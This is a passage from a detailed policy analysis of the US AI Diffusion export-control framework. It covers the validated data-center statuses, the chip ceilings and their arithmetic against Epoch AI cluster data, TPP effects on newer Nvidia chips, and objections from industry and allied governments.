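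The ceilings for national status could have put established operators at a disadvantage. BIS excluded chips exported before 2025 from the country caps, but the paragraph on national status has no such exclusion and refers to the company's whole installed base. A company that had bought 15,000 H100s in 2024 might have had only 25,000 left under its first ceiling, while a new competitor would have had the full 40,000.

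### Universal status

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a trusted country could apply for universal status. With one authorization, such a company could build data centers in every country except Macau and the embargoed countries. It had no fixed ceiling, but it had to keep most of its computing power in trusted countries:

- It could put at most 25% in all other countries combined.
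- It could put at most 7% in any one of those countries.
- An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

The percentages applied to the total computing power owned by the company and all its parents and subsidiaries. An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could place up to 250,000 in capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. It would need sites in at least four capped countries to use the full 25%. It could put another 250,000 in allied countries such as Japan or France, and the other 500,000 would have to stay in the United States.

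The White House expected the 7% share to come to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A company would have needed nearly 2.9 million chips in total for its share to reach even 200,000. For a smaller company, national status allowed more chips in a country than universal status did. With a million H100-equivalents in total, the American company in the example could install 70,000 in Malaysia under its universal status, while a Malaysian company with national status could have 320,000 there by 2027. The American company would need about 4.6 million in total to match that.

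One advantage of percentages over fixed ceilings was that BIS did not have to guess how fast the industry would grow. A company that doubled its capacity at home could also double it abroad. Once a company reached the limits, it could keep expanding in capped countries only if it kept building at home.

| | Ordinary license | National status | Universal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it applied | One country | One country | Every country except Macau and the embargoed countries |
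| Limit on quantity | Country cap, shared by all licensed buyers | Fixed ceiling for each company | Share of the company's own total |
| Time for a decision | None set in the framework | None set in the framework | 30 days from a complete application, "as appropriate" |
| Moving chips to another country | New license | Authorization for that country | Notice 60 days ahead |
| Extra conditions before approval | Possible | Possible, depending on the location | None beyond the standard list |

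A company with universal status also had to notify BIS of each new data center at least 180 days before any chips went there. BIS would use the time to add the location to the public list of validated companies, so sellers could check it. The company could ask BIS to list a corporate address instead of the site's, and could show sellers its approval letter while the list was out of date. Six months is a long time in a business that replaces its chips about every year or two, but a company could give notice while the building was still under construction.

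### What applicants had to tell BIS

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what a company had to include in its application, and officials could ask for more. The company had to describe the physical security of each site, its controls on employees' access, its cybersecurity plan and its network layout. It also had to explain how much computing power each intended use required and disclose any business with the governments or armed forces of embargoed countries.

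The framework added a few requirements for national status. The applicant had to list current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. BIS had asked all data centers for this list in 2024. The applicant also had to explain how it could verify that its chips were still in the authorized country.

To check a chip's location, BIS suggested measuring how long the chip took to answer a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the machine that answered can be at most 200 kilometers away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since busy networks also cause delays. The method also depends on knowing that the reply came from the chip in question and not from another machine left at the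 original site.

Applying carried little legal risk. If the committee turned a company down, the company could still apply for ordinary licenses and faced no new license requirement as a result.

The agency contradicted itself on whether national status required a promise from the host government. Under section 748.15 of the regulations, US officials "may" seek assurances before granting the status, but the new supplement 10 made companies eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States. Under the supplement, if either government ended the arrangement, companies with national status could lose it, and companies with universal status could lose the right to operate in that country. A compliant data center could therefore lose access to new chips because of a diplomatic dispute.

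### Security conditions

Supplement 10 contains 19 numbered paragraphs of conditions, many of which go well beyond physical security and cybersecurity. A company could not have ties, including joint research, to military or intelligence bodies covered by US export restrictions. It had to follow the US rules that restrict Americans' investments in certain Chinese technology, even if it had no American owners. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in embargoed countries, and on equipment and services that the US telecommunications regulator lists as a security risk, including Huawei's.

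The data center had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's security baseline for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company needed plans to detect tampering, prevent anyone from seizing the chips and dispose of old ones safely. People who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country could not enter the data center unescorted.

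Some of the strictest conditions protected the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to store them on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could copy the weights out through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, well-defined interface. For weights that take up one terabyte, the dividing line works out as:

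1 trillion bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds in six months ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

This is far slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so almost any useful link to the stored weights would have needed the narrow interface.

The company also had to report its chips, but BIS gave two sets of dates. Section 748.15 required reports by January 15 and July 15, with the current inventory, the dates on which chips had arrived and, for national status, a list of customers. Supplement 10 required reports on February 1 and August 1, with the number and type of chips at each facility and any that the company had lost, moved or resold. The contents only partly overlapped, so a cautious company would have filed four reports a year until BIS clarified the requirements.

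### When one company owned the chips and another ran them

Different companies may own a data center's chips, operate them, and own the building. BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for applying for validated status. If a different company operated the chips, it needed validated status too. Other companies, such as a landlord or a security contractor, did not need it, but BIS could require written assurances from them.

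Suppose an Emirati investment fund owned 30,000 H100s in Kenya, an American cloud company ran them, and a Kenyan property company owned the building. The fund would apply for national status for Kenya. Under the regulation, if the owner had national status, the operator had to have it too. The preamble required only that the operator have validated status of some kind, which universal status would seem to satisfy. An American operator with universal status might therefore have needed a second authorization to run the fund's chips at a site that it could have filled with its own chips under its universal status.

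The regulation also doesn't specify whose ceiling the 30,000 chips would count against. If they counted against both the fund's and the American company's, splitting ownership from operation would have reduced the total number of chips the two could install in Kenya.

Despite these problems, vetting both the owner and the operator of a cluster addressed a serious weakness. The operator controls who can log in, while the owner may know little about the cluster's daily use. If BIS had vetted only the owner, a respectable fund could have obtained the chips and handed them to a company that would have failed the vetting. If BIS had vetted only the operator, the owner could have sold the chips or replaced the operator. Customers who only rented computing power did not need the status themselves.

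### What BIS got for the extra chips

BIS intended the caps to push companies toward validated status, writing that they would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions". A company in a capped country could accept the security conditions or compete for the chips left under the cap. As CSIS observed, the framework governed how many chips buyers could import, and also where they could use them and how they had to secure them.

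Buyers had to tell officials much more in return for larger quantities. A small buyer sent them a certificate that did not give the number of chips. Officials could see from a licensed buyer's purchase order what it planned to receive. A validated company would give them an inventory for each site at least twice a year and an outside assessor's confirmation of its security, and they could visit to check. Inspecting one large company was also more practical than inspecting many small buyers. It would take 188 buyers, each using a full annual small-purchase allowance, to bring in as many H100s as one company with national status could hold in 2027. BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia and could hardly have visited them all.

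The exchange makes most sense if the main danger is that chips or model weights will disappear from a data center. Counting servers and checking their location can reveal missing chips, and the cybersecurity conditions would make theft harder. It is a weaker protection against a company that keeps all its chips but misuses them. A validated company could not, without permission from BIS, train a controlled model outside the trusted countries or rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside them. But 320,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about nine days, assuming they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed:

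10^26 ÷ (320,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 790,000 seconds

The chip ceiling would therefore not have stopped a company with national status from breaking the training rule. BIS would have depended on the company's own monitoring and usage logs, and on inspectors noticing something wrong in them. A short training run between two inspections would have been hard to detect if the company falsified its records.

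Companies could also have received the extra chips before much of the security was in place. BIS gave them until January 15, 2026 to meet the conditions on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. When it applied, a company only had to certify that it would meet them by then, so BIS would have been relying on promises for much of 2025. By the deadline, the ceiling for national status would already have reached 120,000 H100s. The delay was probably unavoidable if BIS wanted anyone to use the program in its first year, since it takes time to bring a data center up to FedRAMP High.

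Validated status was also less practical for small data centers. The conditions were the same for a site with 3,000 chips as for one with 300,000, and many of the costs of meeting them, such as annual assessments and background checks, do not shrink in proportion to the site. A university that wanted 5,000 H100s at once would have had to compete for room under the country cap, spread its purchases over several years, or rent from a validated company.

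### Did any data center receive the status?

It is unclear whether any company received validated status. BIS was supposed to publish the names of approved companies in supplement 7 to part 748 of the export regulations. The framework amended several other supplements to that part in January 2025, but added no data centers to supplement 7.

Approvals after that date were possible because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had made some license exceptions and authorizations available immediately for companies that could move quickly, although nobody had to comply with the framework until May 15, 2025. *New BIS License Types C76*, a notice about the government's electronic filing system, told exporters to enter the code C76 for shipments under universal status and C77 for national status. The system was therefore ready for such shipments, but the codes don't show whether any took place.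 Probably few applications were approved, because companies had less than four months to prepare them before BIS announced that it would drop the framework, and those seeking national status may also have needed an agreement between two governments.

The conditions were still in the federal regulation in August 2026, fifteen months after that announcement, according to CustomsMobile's copy, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

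## How were the thresholds chosen, and do the numbers hold up?

BIS explained the purpose of its chip thresholds but did not publish the analysis behind any of them. It described the small-purchase limit as well below the quantity needed to train the most advanced models, and the ceilings for national status as about a year behind the clusters it expected leading developers to need. Both claims are fairly consistent with simple arithmetic and the data centers companies built in 2025 and 2026, although the ceilings would have fallen much further behind during 2027. The country cap is harder to reconcile with BIS's explanation.

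### BIS's reasoning

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not measure how dangerous a future model would be, so it relied on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. BIS called this a "reasonable proxy" for performance, because more compute generally produces a better model when the design stays the same. Finishing a very large training run within months requires thousands of advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits training. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available.

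BIS set the threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations. Models trained with less were already stored around the world, so BIS thought controlling them would be useless. It also reported that technical experts across the government expected the next generation of models to make activities that threaten US security much easier. According to CSIS, 10^26 operations was ten times the compute used to train models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

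BIS's explanations of the chip thresholds were shorter. It wrote that the country cap would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". It based the ceilings for national status on "an extensive analysis" of the clusters needed to train the largest models and of how fast those clusters would grow. But it did not publish that analysis, its forecast of cluster sizes or the length of training run it assumed. It gave no derivation for 26.9 million or 790 million TPP.

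Every ceiling for national status is exactly 15,825 TPP multiplied by a round number, from 40,000 in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so officials almost certainly chose a number of H100s and then converted it to TPP. The ceilings rise in even steps, by 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter for the rest of that year. A forecast is unlikely to produce such neat numbers, so officials probably picked convenient figures from a rough range in the analysis.

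The other two limits are also close to round numbers of H100s, but it's not obvious why BIS chose 1,700 for small purchases. Perhaps officials looked at the sizes of past orders, since the White House said the overwhelming majority were smaller than that, and then checked that 1,700 chips were too few for frontier training.

### How long would training take?

An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. Real training runs are slower, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put the highest speed that an H100 can reach in practice at more than 25% below Nvidia's published figure, even on repeated matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI training. Assuming that a cluster sustains 40% of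 its peak, the training time is:

time in seconds = 10^26 ÷ (number of H100s × 989 trillion × 0.4)

| Threshold | H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's small-purchase allowance | 1,700 | 4.7 years | 5 × 10^24 |
| National ceiling, early 2025 | 40,000 | 73 days | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Country cap | 50,000 | 58 days | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| National ceiling, 2027 | 320,000 | 9 days | 9.8 × 10^26 |

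Training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times, because an H100 works twice as fast at that precision.

The small-purchase limit was low by this measure. No developer would spend 4.7 years on a training run, since its chips and methods would be obsolete long before the end. A buyer that received 1,700 more H100s every January could have finished in about 2.6 years, which is still far too slow to compete with the leading developers. The limit was less restrictive for older models. A run of 10^25 operations, which CSIS treated as the level of GPT-4, would take less than six months on 1,700 H100s.

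The country cap fits BIS's explanation less well. A company that used a country's whole cap for a single cluster could have performed 10^26 operations in two months, enough to train the kind of model whose weights BIS wanted to control. The cap would have kept a country's developers behind the frontier only if several buyers shared the chips, or if developers elsewhere had moved well beyond 10^26. CSIS described 50,000 H100s as more than double the compute used to train GPT-4, which was trained on about 25,000 A100s. That comparison is based on the number of chips. Measured in TPP, 50,000 H100s are more than six times as powerful as 25,000 A100s.

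Even the lowest ceiling for national status allowed enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations in under three months. The ceilings therefore made sense only if the frontier kept advancing. BIS expected that by the time a company in a capped country had 100,000 or 300,000 H100s, the leading developers would have much larger clusters and be training models with several times as many operations.

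### Would the ceilings have stayed a year behind?

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. By its estimates, the largest single site had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024, 470,000 in December 2025 and 760,000 in May 2026. The computing power of the largest site therefore doubled about every seven months.

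One way to test BIS's ceiling for each quarter is to measure how much earlier the record had reached that level. Epoch AI's series begins in August 2024, too late to test the ceilings for the first half of 2025.

| Quarter | National ceiling, in H100s | When the largest site reached that size | Lag at the start of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, third | 80,000 | August 2024 or earlier | At least 11 months |
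| 2025, fourth | 100,000 | September 2024 | 13 months |
| 2026, first | 120,000 | February 2025 | 10 months |
| 2026, second | 170,000 | February 2025 | 13 months |
| 2026, third | 220,000 | June 2025 | 12 months |
| 2026, fourth | 270,000 | June 2025 | 15 months |
| 2027, all four | 320,000 | October 2025 | 15 months, rising to 27 by the end of the year |

The forecast that BIS published in January 2025 held up well. The lag would have stayed close to 12 months through most of 2026. The ceilings tripled in their first year and grew 2.7-fold in their second, roughly matching the actual growth of the largest sites.

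The forecast would have failed in 2027, because BIS kept the ceiling at 320,000 for the whole year. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its November 2026 overview, *AI data centers*, listed Colossus 2 as the largest in the world. To trail Colossus 2 by only 12 months, the ceiling would have had to reach about 1.1 million by July 2027. BIS had promised annual reviews and might have raised the ceiling, but the regulation did not require an increase.

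A one-year lag also meant a large gap in size. In April 2026, the ceiling of 170,000 was a quarter of the 690,000 at the largest site. Because clusters grow 3.3-fold a year, any company a year behind has less than a third of the leader's computing power.

CSIS wrote that 100,000 H100s, the ceiling for the end of 2025, was three times the capacity of Colossus, the largest US cluster in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that Colossus already had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February. If those estimates are right, the ceiling was no higher than the capacity of the largest cluster a year earlier, as BIS intended.

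Epoch AI expects a record site's true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate about 80% of the time, and the date to be within three months. The largest data center may not be the largest training cluster, since its owner may divide the chips among many jobs. If the leading developers trained on only part of their largest sites, the real lag was shorter than the lag in the table.

The same data include some large sites in capped countries, where the ceilings never took effect because BIS did not enforce the framework. DayOne's campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the framework would have allowed one company with national status 120,000 in the country. Oracle's site at Batam in Indonesia had 84,000 by April, more than the country cap but within the ceiling for a company with national status. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United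 Arab Emirates, which belongs to the Emirati company G42, was due to open in December 2026 with 250,000, just under the ceiling of 270,000. Epoch AI projects two million there by the start of 2028. Advanced chips for the Emirates still needed a US export license under the 2023 controls.

The ceilings would have constrained some real projects, though it is hard to say by how much. Epoch AI does not list who owns the chips at Nusajaya, and if several companies own them, each could have had its own ceiling.

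### Fewer chips with each generation

Nvidia's specifications for the GB200, the GB300 and the newer Rubin show how quickly the number of chips allowed under a fixed TPP limit falls. The last column compares how fast a country could train a model in 16-bit arithmetic if it filled its cap with each type of chip.

| Chip | TPP | Small-purchase limit | Country cap | National ceiling, 2027 | 16-bit speed of a full country cap |
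|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,699 | 49,899 | 319,859 | 100% |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 672 | 19,750 | 126,600 | 100% |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 448 | 13,166 | 84,400 | 67% |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 192 | 5,642 | 36,171 | 46% |

Nvidia's sales shifted quickly to newer chips. By January 2026, it was earning most of its AI revenue from the B300, the same generation as the GB300, and less than 10% from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). CSIS had predicted in early 2025 that a country cap would cover about 6,400 chips of the kind on sale in 2027. The cap would have covered about 5,600 Rubin chips, which Nvidia was already selling in 2026.

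Nvidia's main product for large buyers is now a rack of 72 chips. A buyer using the small-purchase exception could have received nine racks of GB200s in a year, six of GB300s or two of Rubins. A seller would have had to notify BIS before shipping even one rack of GB300s or Rubins, because each, unlike a GB200 rack, exceeds 3.2 million TPP. BIS presumably meant the notice to apply to fairly large orders, but it would have come to cover an order for a single standard rack.

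Fewer chips can provide as much computing power, but a fixed cap shrinks relative to what the leaders have. The country cap equaled half of the largest data center in September 2024 but less than 5% of Colossus 2. By the same comparison, the small-purchase limit went from 1.7% to about 0.15%.

BIS handled this problem better in its control on model weights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this threshold would rise automatically as developers published more capable open models. BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model when anyone could download a better one. It could have tied the chip thresholds to something similar, such as a fraction of the largest known cluster, but buyers would then have found it harder to plan. BIS said it chose a three-year schedule to make the limits predictable.

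### Lower precision and TPP

Some of the decline in the table comes from low-precision arithmetic, because only a chip's highest TPP score counts. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 performs 4-bit operations 50% faster than the GB200, and 8-bit and 16-bit operations at the same speed. The GB300's TPP is therefore 50% higher.

A country that filled its cap with newer chips would have had less training capacity. It could have bought a third fewer GB300s than GB200s, and each GB300 would have been no faster at 16-bit training. At 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations would have taken about 58 days with GB200s, 88 with GB300s and 128 with Rubins.

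The effect depends on how the buyer uses the chips. For running a finished model in 4-bit arithmetic, a GB300 is up to 50% faster than a GB200, so the higher score is fair. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 in both 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, but only 64,000 in 16-bit. A developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic on Rubins would get as much from the cap as with H100s. If developers move to 4-bit training, which Nvidia already advertises Rubin for, the GB300's score will look reasonable too.

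BIS could have reduced the distortion by counting only 8-bit or 16-bit speed toward the quantity limits. But a chip company might then have gotten around the limits by designing chips with modest speeds at those precisions and very high speeds at 4 bits. Using each chip's highest score closes that loophole, but it sometimes counts a chip for too much against the buyer's limit.

Because TPP is based on published speeds, it also gave chip companies a reason to stop exaggerating them. Patel and colleagues suggested that Nvidia and AMD might begin to publish more realistic figures, since higher advertised speeds would use up more of a customer's allowance.

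Electric power is easier to observe from outside a data center, but it is a worse guide to computing power. In November 2026 the largest site by power was Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts but more computing power.

### Does the number of chips measure risk?

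All these calculations assume that a buyer with more chips can create a more dangerous model. A week after BIS announced the framework, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), a report on the assumptions behind US AI policy, describes R1 as an engineering feat that greatly lowered the barrier to spreading AI. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argued that DeepSeek's success with limited compute suggests that technical adaptation can make up for a shortage of chips.

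If better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. A buyer with 1,700 H100s could then reach it in just over six months, instead of 4.7 years. The real rate of improvement is uncertain and differs between tasks, but steady improvement at any rate weakens a fixed threshold.

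Defenders of chip limits reply that efficiency gains help everyone, so a leading developer can apply the same methods to a much larger cluster and stay ahead. CSIS thought that China still lacked enough compute to run models at scale, even after DeepSeek. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Success Reveals the Need for Smarter U.S. Export Controls* (2025), concluded that the controls should become more targeted and responsive, and rejected the view that they had backfired.

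This reply works if the aim is to preserve a lead. It is much weaker if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because that ability does not become harmless when a rival has a better model. BIS wanted both to keep the United States in the lead and to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile governments and terrorists. For the second aim, chip limits can mainly delay access. The benefits BIS listed for the framework include time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a study for RAND, describes the same limit, in that more actors have a reason to acquire a capability as the cost of copying it falls.

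The link between chips and risk is also weaker for inference (running a finished model), which takes far fewer chips than training. According to SemiAnalysis, a GB300 has 278 gigabytes of usable memory, so four can hold a model with one terabyte of weights. The 448 GB300s allowed under the small-purchase exception could hold 112 copies, each able to serve several users at once. The limit would have done little to stop a buyer from misusing a downloaded or stolen model.

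Some chips suitable for inference did not count toward a country's cap. Rhodium Group noted that one of them, Nvidia's H20, a slower chip made for the Chinese market, fell below BIS's performance threshold. Quantity still matters for large-scale inference, because a government that wants to monitor a whole population, or run a million AI agents, needs many more chips than a small group planning one attack. BIS also did not restrict access through apps and programming interfaces, so it was not trying to ration AI use in general.

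Reinforcement learning falls between the two. A model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, and separate groups of chips can do this without constantly exchanging data. The total number of chips still limits how much training a developer can do, but the size of any one cluster matters less. It is also unclear whether BIS would have counted the generation of attempts toward 10^26 operations. Its definition included all later training, such as fine-tuning, but excluded the "collection and curation" of training data. A developer might have argued that generating attempts was data collection.

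A company could have got around the national ceilings more directly by training across several sites, because each ceiling applied to one company in one country. A company with national status in four countries could have had 1.28 million H100-equivalents by 2027, more than Colossus 2 in 2026. If it could use them together, it would not have been a year behind anyone. However, Epoch AI says that developers still rarely link several campuses into one training cluster and have demonstrated it only below frontier scale. A limit on the company's worldwide total would have addressed this better than separate national ceilings.

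## Who objected to the framework, and which objections stand?

Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft, the main US technology trade associations, the European Commission and several countries whose chip imports it capped opposed the framework. Anthropic, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on China, and some former Biden officials supported it. The opponents made a good case against the ranking of allies, the cost of the rules for mid-sized data centers and the lack of public consultation. They had much weaker evidence for their most common claim, that the framework would give China the world's AI market. Few of them objected to checking large buyers more closely than small ones.

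### Lost sales and Chinese suppliers

Oracle, which rents out computing power worldwide, criticized the framework before BIS had published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck (2024) predicted that the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI deployments to China. A few weeks later, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) said the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%.

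The president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) warned the Commerce Department that the rule would "cede the global market to U.S. competitors", in a letter quoted in Fox News' *Biden looks to limit AI product exports*. ITI represents companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to Freifeld. The trade group TechNet later made a similar argument to the Trump administration. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* compares the danger of losing the market with China's rise in 5G telecommunications. It says Microsoft's customers in capped countries already worried that they would not be able to buy enough computing power.

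All of these companies had sales at stake. Nvidia held more than 80% of the market for the graphics processors used in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected that investment to put the company over the 7% limit for a single capped country. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

Glueck's 80% figure is not credible. He supported it with a link to a newspaper article and no calculation. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis data, estimated that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that the trusted countries, including the United States, together had more than three-quarters. By that measure, American firms would have lost less than a quarter of the market even if they had lost every sale everywhere else. The framework still let them sell to capped countries, up to the limits.

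Chinese suppliers could not have filled the gap quickly either. CSIS judged Huawei at least one to two generations behind in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity. Anthropic told BIS that Huawei's newest chip did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that only about a fifth of Huawei's 910B chips came out of production without defects. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who otherwise criticized the framework, disagreed that Huawei could use it to gain influence abroad.

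Glueck (2025) replied in a further post, *America Last*, that buyers could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. But this requires a supplier with plenty of chips, and Huawei was short of manufacturing capacity.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, gave BIS two examples of Chinese competition in emerging markets, Alibaba's expansion of its cloud services and a Huawei data center in Egypt. Huawei had unveiled the data center in May 2024, eight months before BIS published the framework, so American companies already faced this competition. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, made a similar point when asked whether US controls would speed up China's efforts to replace American technology. According to The National (2025), he said the Chinese were already "doing what they want to do".

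How much Nvidia would have lost also depends on whether American firms had unsold chips. Anthropic argued that demand exceeded supply and would for years. In that case, a chip that Nvidia could not sell in Malaysia would probably have gone to a buyer in Texas, and Nvidia would have lost little. Patel and colleagues likewise thought the framework might not reduce total shipments much, because companies would move their projects to trusted countries or have the big American cloud companies run them. They did expect Nvidia to lose some sales of chips that would otherwise have served Chinese companies, which was part of what BIS wanted.

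Nobody can test the predictions directly, since the caps never took effect. The closest evidence comes from the Gulf. Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates had needed a US license since 2023, and the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, report that the delays frustrated both companies. But the Emiratis waited, and G42 went on to plan one of the world's largest data centers for OpenAI. This suggests that buyers will tolerate long delays to get American chips. It is weaker evidence of how they would react to a fixed cap, because a company waiting for a license can still hope to get everything it wants.

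Malaysia shows what the United States gained and lost by dropping the caps. CSIS expected the framework to hurt Malaysia more than any other country. Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of it. CSIS also expected the data center company DayOne to lease much of its new capacity to ByteDance. By January 2026, DayOne's Nusajaya campus was well above the framework's ceiling for one company. American chip companies had probably made sales that the framework would have limited, and some of the computing power had probably gone to a Chinese company.

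Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment researchers sympathetic to the framework's aims, expected smugglers to shift to countries with weaker controls. Smuggling through Southeast Asia had followed controls on the Middle East and Central Asia, and they thought controls on Southeast Asia might push it to India or Latin America. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, thought the framework was too rigid for allies but also expected China to exploit the gaps left by its removal. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling through 2025 is consistent with these warnings, but it doesn't show how many of the smuggled chips the framework would have stopped.

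CSIS made a more careful, longer-term version of the objection. Instead of switching to Huawei, capped countries might slowly build a modest AI industry of their own that depended on neither the United States nor China. The control on model weights did not apply to published models, so these countries would also have had a reason to favor open models, where Chinese developers are strong. This could take a decade, so Huawei's weakness in 2025 does little to answer the objection.

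### Allies in the capped group

The framework trusted ten EU member states and capped chip exports to the other 17. Virkkunen and Šefčovič, two members of the European Commission, said on the day of the announcement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament (2025) worried that the split would disrupt the single market, in which companies are meant to operate on the same terms in every member state. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) asked the United States to treat the whole EU as trusted.

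Poland's digital affairs minister called the decision "incomprehensible", and his ministry complained that nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). But his deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said the country was using less than 10% of its new limit, which would mean fewer than 5,000 H100s in use. He called the cap a long-term problem that would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, as Notes from Poland (2025) reported. The government's immediate objection was to Poland's ranking. The minister said the United States did not understand that it had a loyal ally.

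Swissinfo reported that Switzerland's federal technology institutes were dismayed and that its economics minister tried to get the decision reversed. It later reported that the country had hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington. Glueck claimed that Switzerland and Poland had been on the trusted list in a leaked draft and had dropped off it within two weeks.

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked why BIS needed a new list. US export rules already had groups of low-risk countries, A:5 and A:6, which exporters had built into their systems. The association also said BIS had left more than twenty NATO allies off the trusted list. The correct number is 19, which is still more than half the alliance.

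Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's objection stands. They accepted the framework's basic structure but would have added the rest of the EU, Iceland, Switzerland and Israel to the trusted group, because they considered the risk of smuggling in these countries low and the diplomatic harm from excluding them high. They also faulted BIS for offering capped countries a larger cap but no stated way to join the trusted group.

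Even if BIS doubted how well some of these governments enforced export controls, the line it drew through the EU would have been hard to police. Trucks cross from Germany into Poland without a customs check, so no customs officer would have stopped a company from moving chips across the border, though the move might have broken US law. A Polish company could also have rented computing power in Germany for most purposes, so the cap restricted where chips were located more than who could use them.

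The ranking did help a few countries. CSIS pointed out that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a license for every advanced chip, could have used the small-purchase exception.

### Paperwork and security costs

Glueck's main complaint about cost was FedRAMP High, the security baseline for validated status, which most commercial data centers have no other reason to adopt. Glueck argued that no data center abroad could comply, because one of the controls requires the site to be under US jurisdiction.

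BIS almost certainly did not mean to apply that control, since validated status existed for data centers abroad. Glueck also exaggerated when he wrote that the requirement covered sites in the trusted countries, because an American company could build in Japan or France under the exception for those countries, without validated status. But he was right about the capped countries. A cloud company that wanted to run ordinary business software on several thousand chips in Brazil would have had to upgrade its data center to government standards or compete for licenses under the cap. His examples were a national health system and a bank looking for money laundering, which have little to do with training frontier models.

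Microsoft, by contrast, wanted to keep the security standards because it thought they reduced the risk of diversion. It also asked for more money for the Commerce Department so that officials could approve applications faster. Anthropic, which disagreed with Microsoft about the caps, also wanted more funding for the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The Semiconductor Industry Association listed smaller problems that would have created a lot of work:

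- The small-purchase exception excluded sales through distributors, although a server maker usually knows who the final customer is. It has to design the system around the customer's power supply and network.
- The exception for chip and server makers covered development, production and storage but left out repair, so a company might have needed a license to send a faulty server back to the factory.
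- BIS gave "ultimate consignee" a special meaning in the small-purchase exception that conflicted with the definition in the rest of the export regulations.

The association also warned that BIS would count the same chips several times as they passed through factories. In its example, unfinished chips with 0.9 million TPP move through several countries and count as 2.7 million against the caps. The warning was probably wrong for most shipments, because the manufacturing exception let private companies send unfinished chips between trusted and capped countries without counting them against the caps.

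BIS estimated 800 extra submissions, each taking between a few minutes and a few hours. At five hours each, they would take 4,000 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. Estimates of the number of capped countries range from 120 (Polskie Radio) to about 150 (Brookings, a Washington think tank), so BIS was expecting only five to seven submissions per capped country, which a single university system could have produced. That count includes license applications, advance notices, inventory reports and a certificate for every small order.

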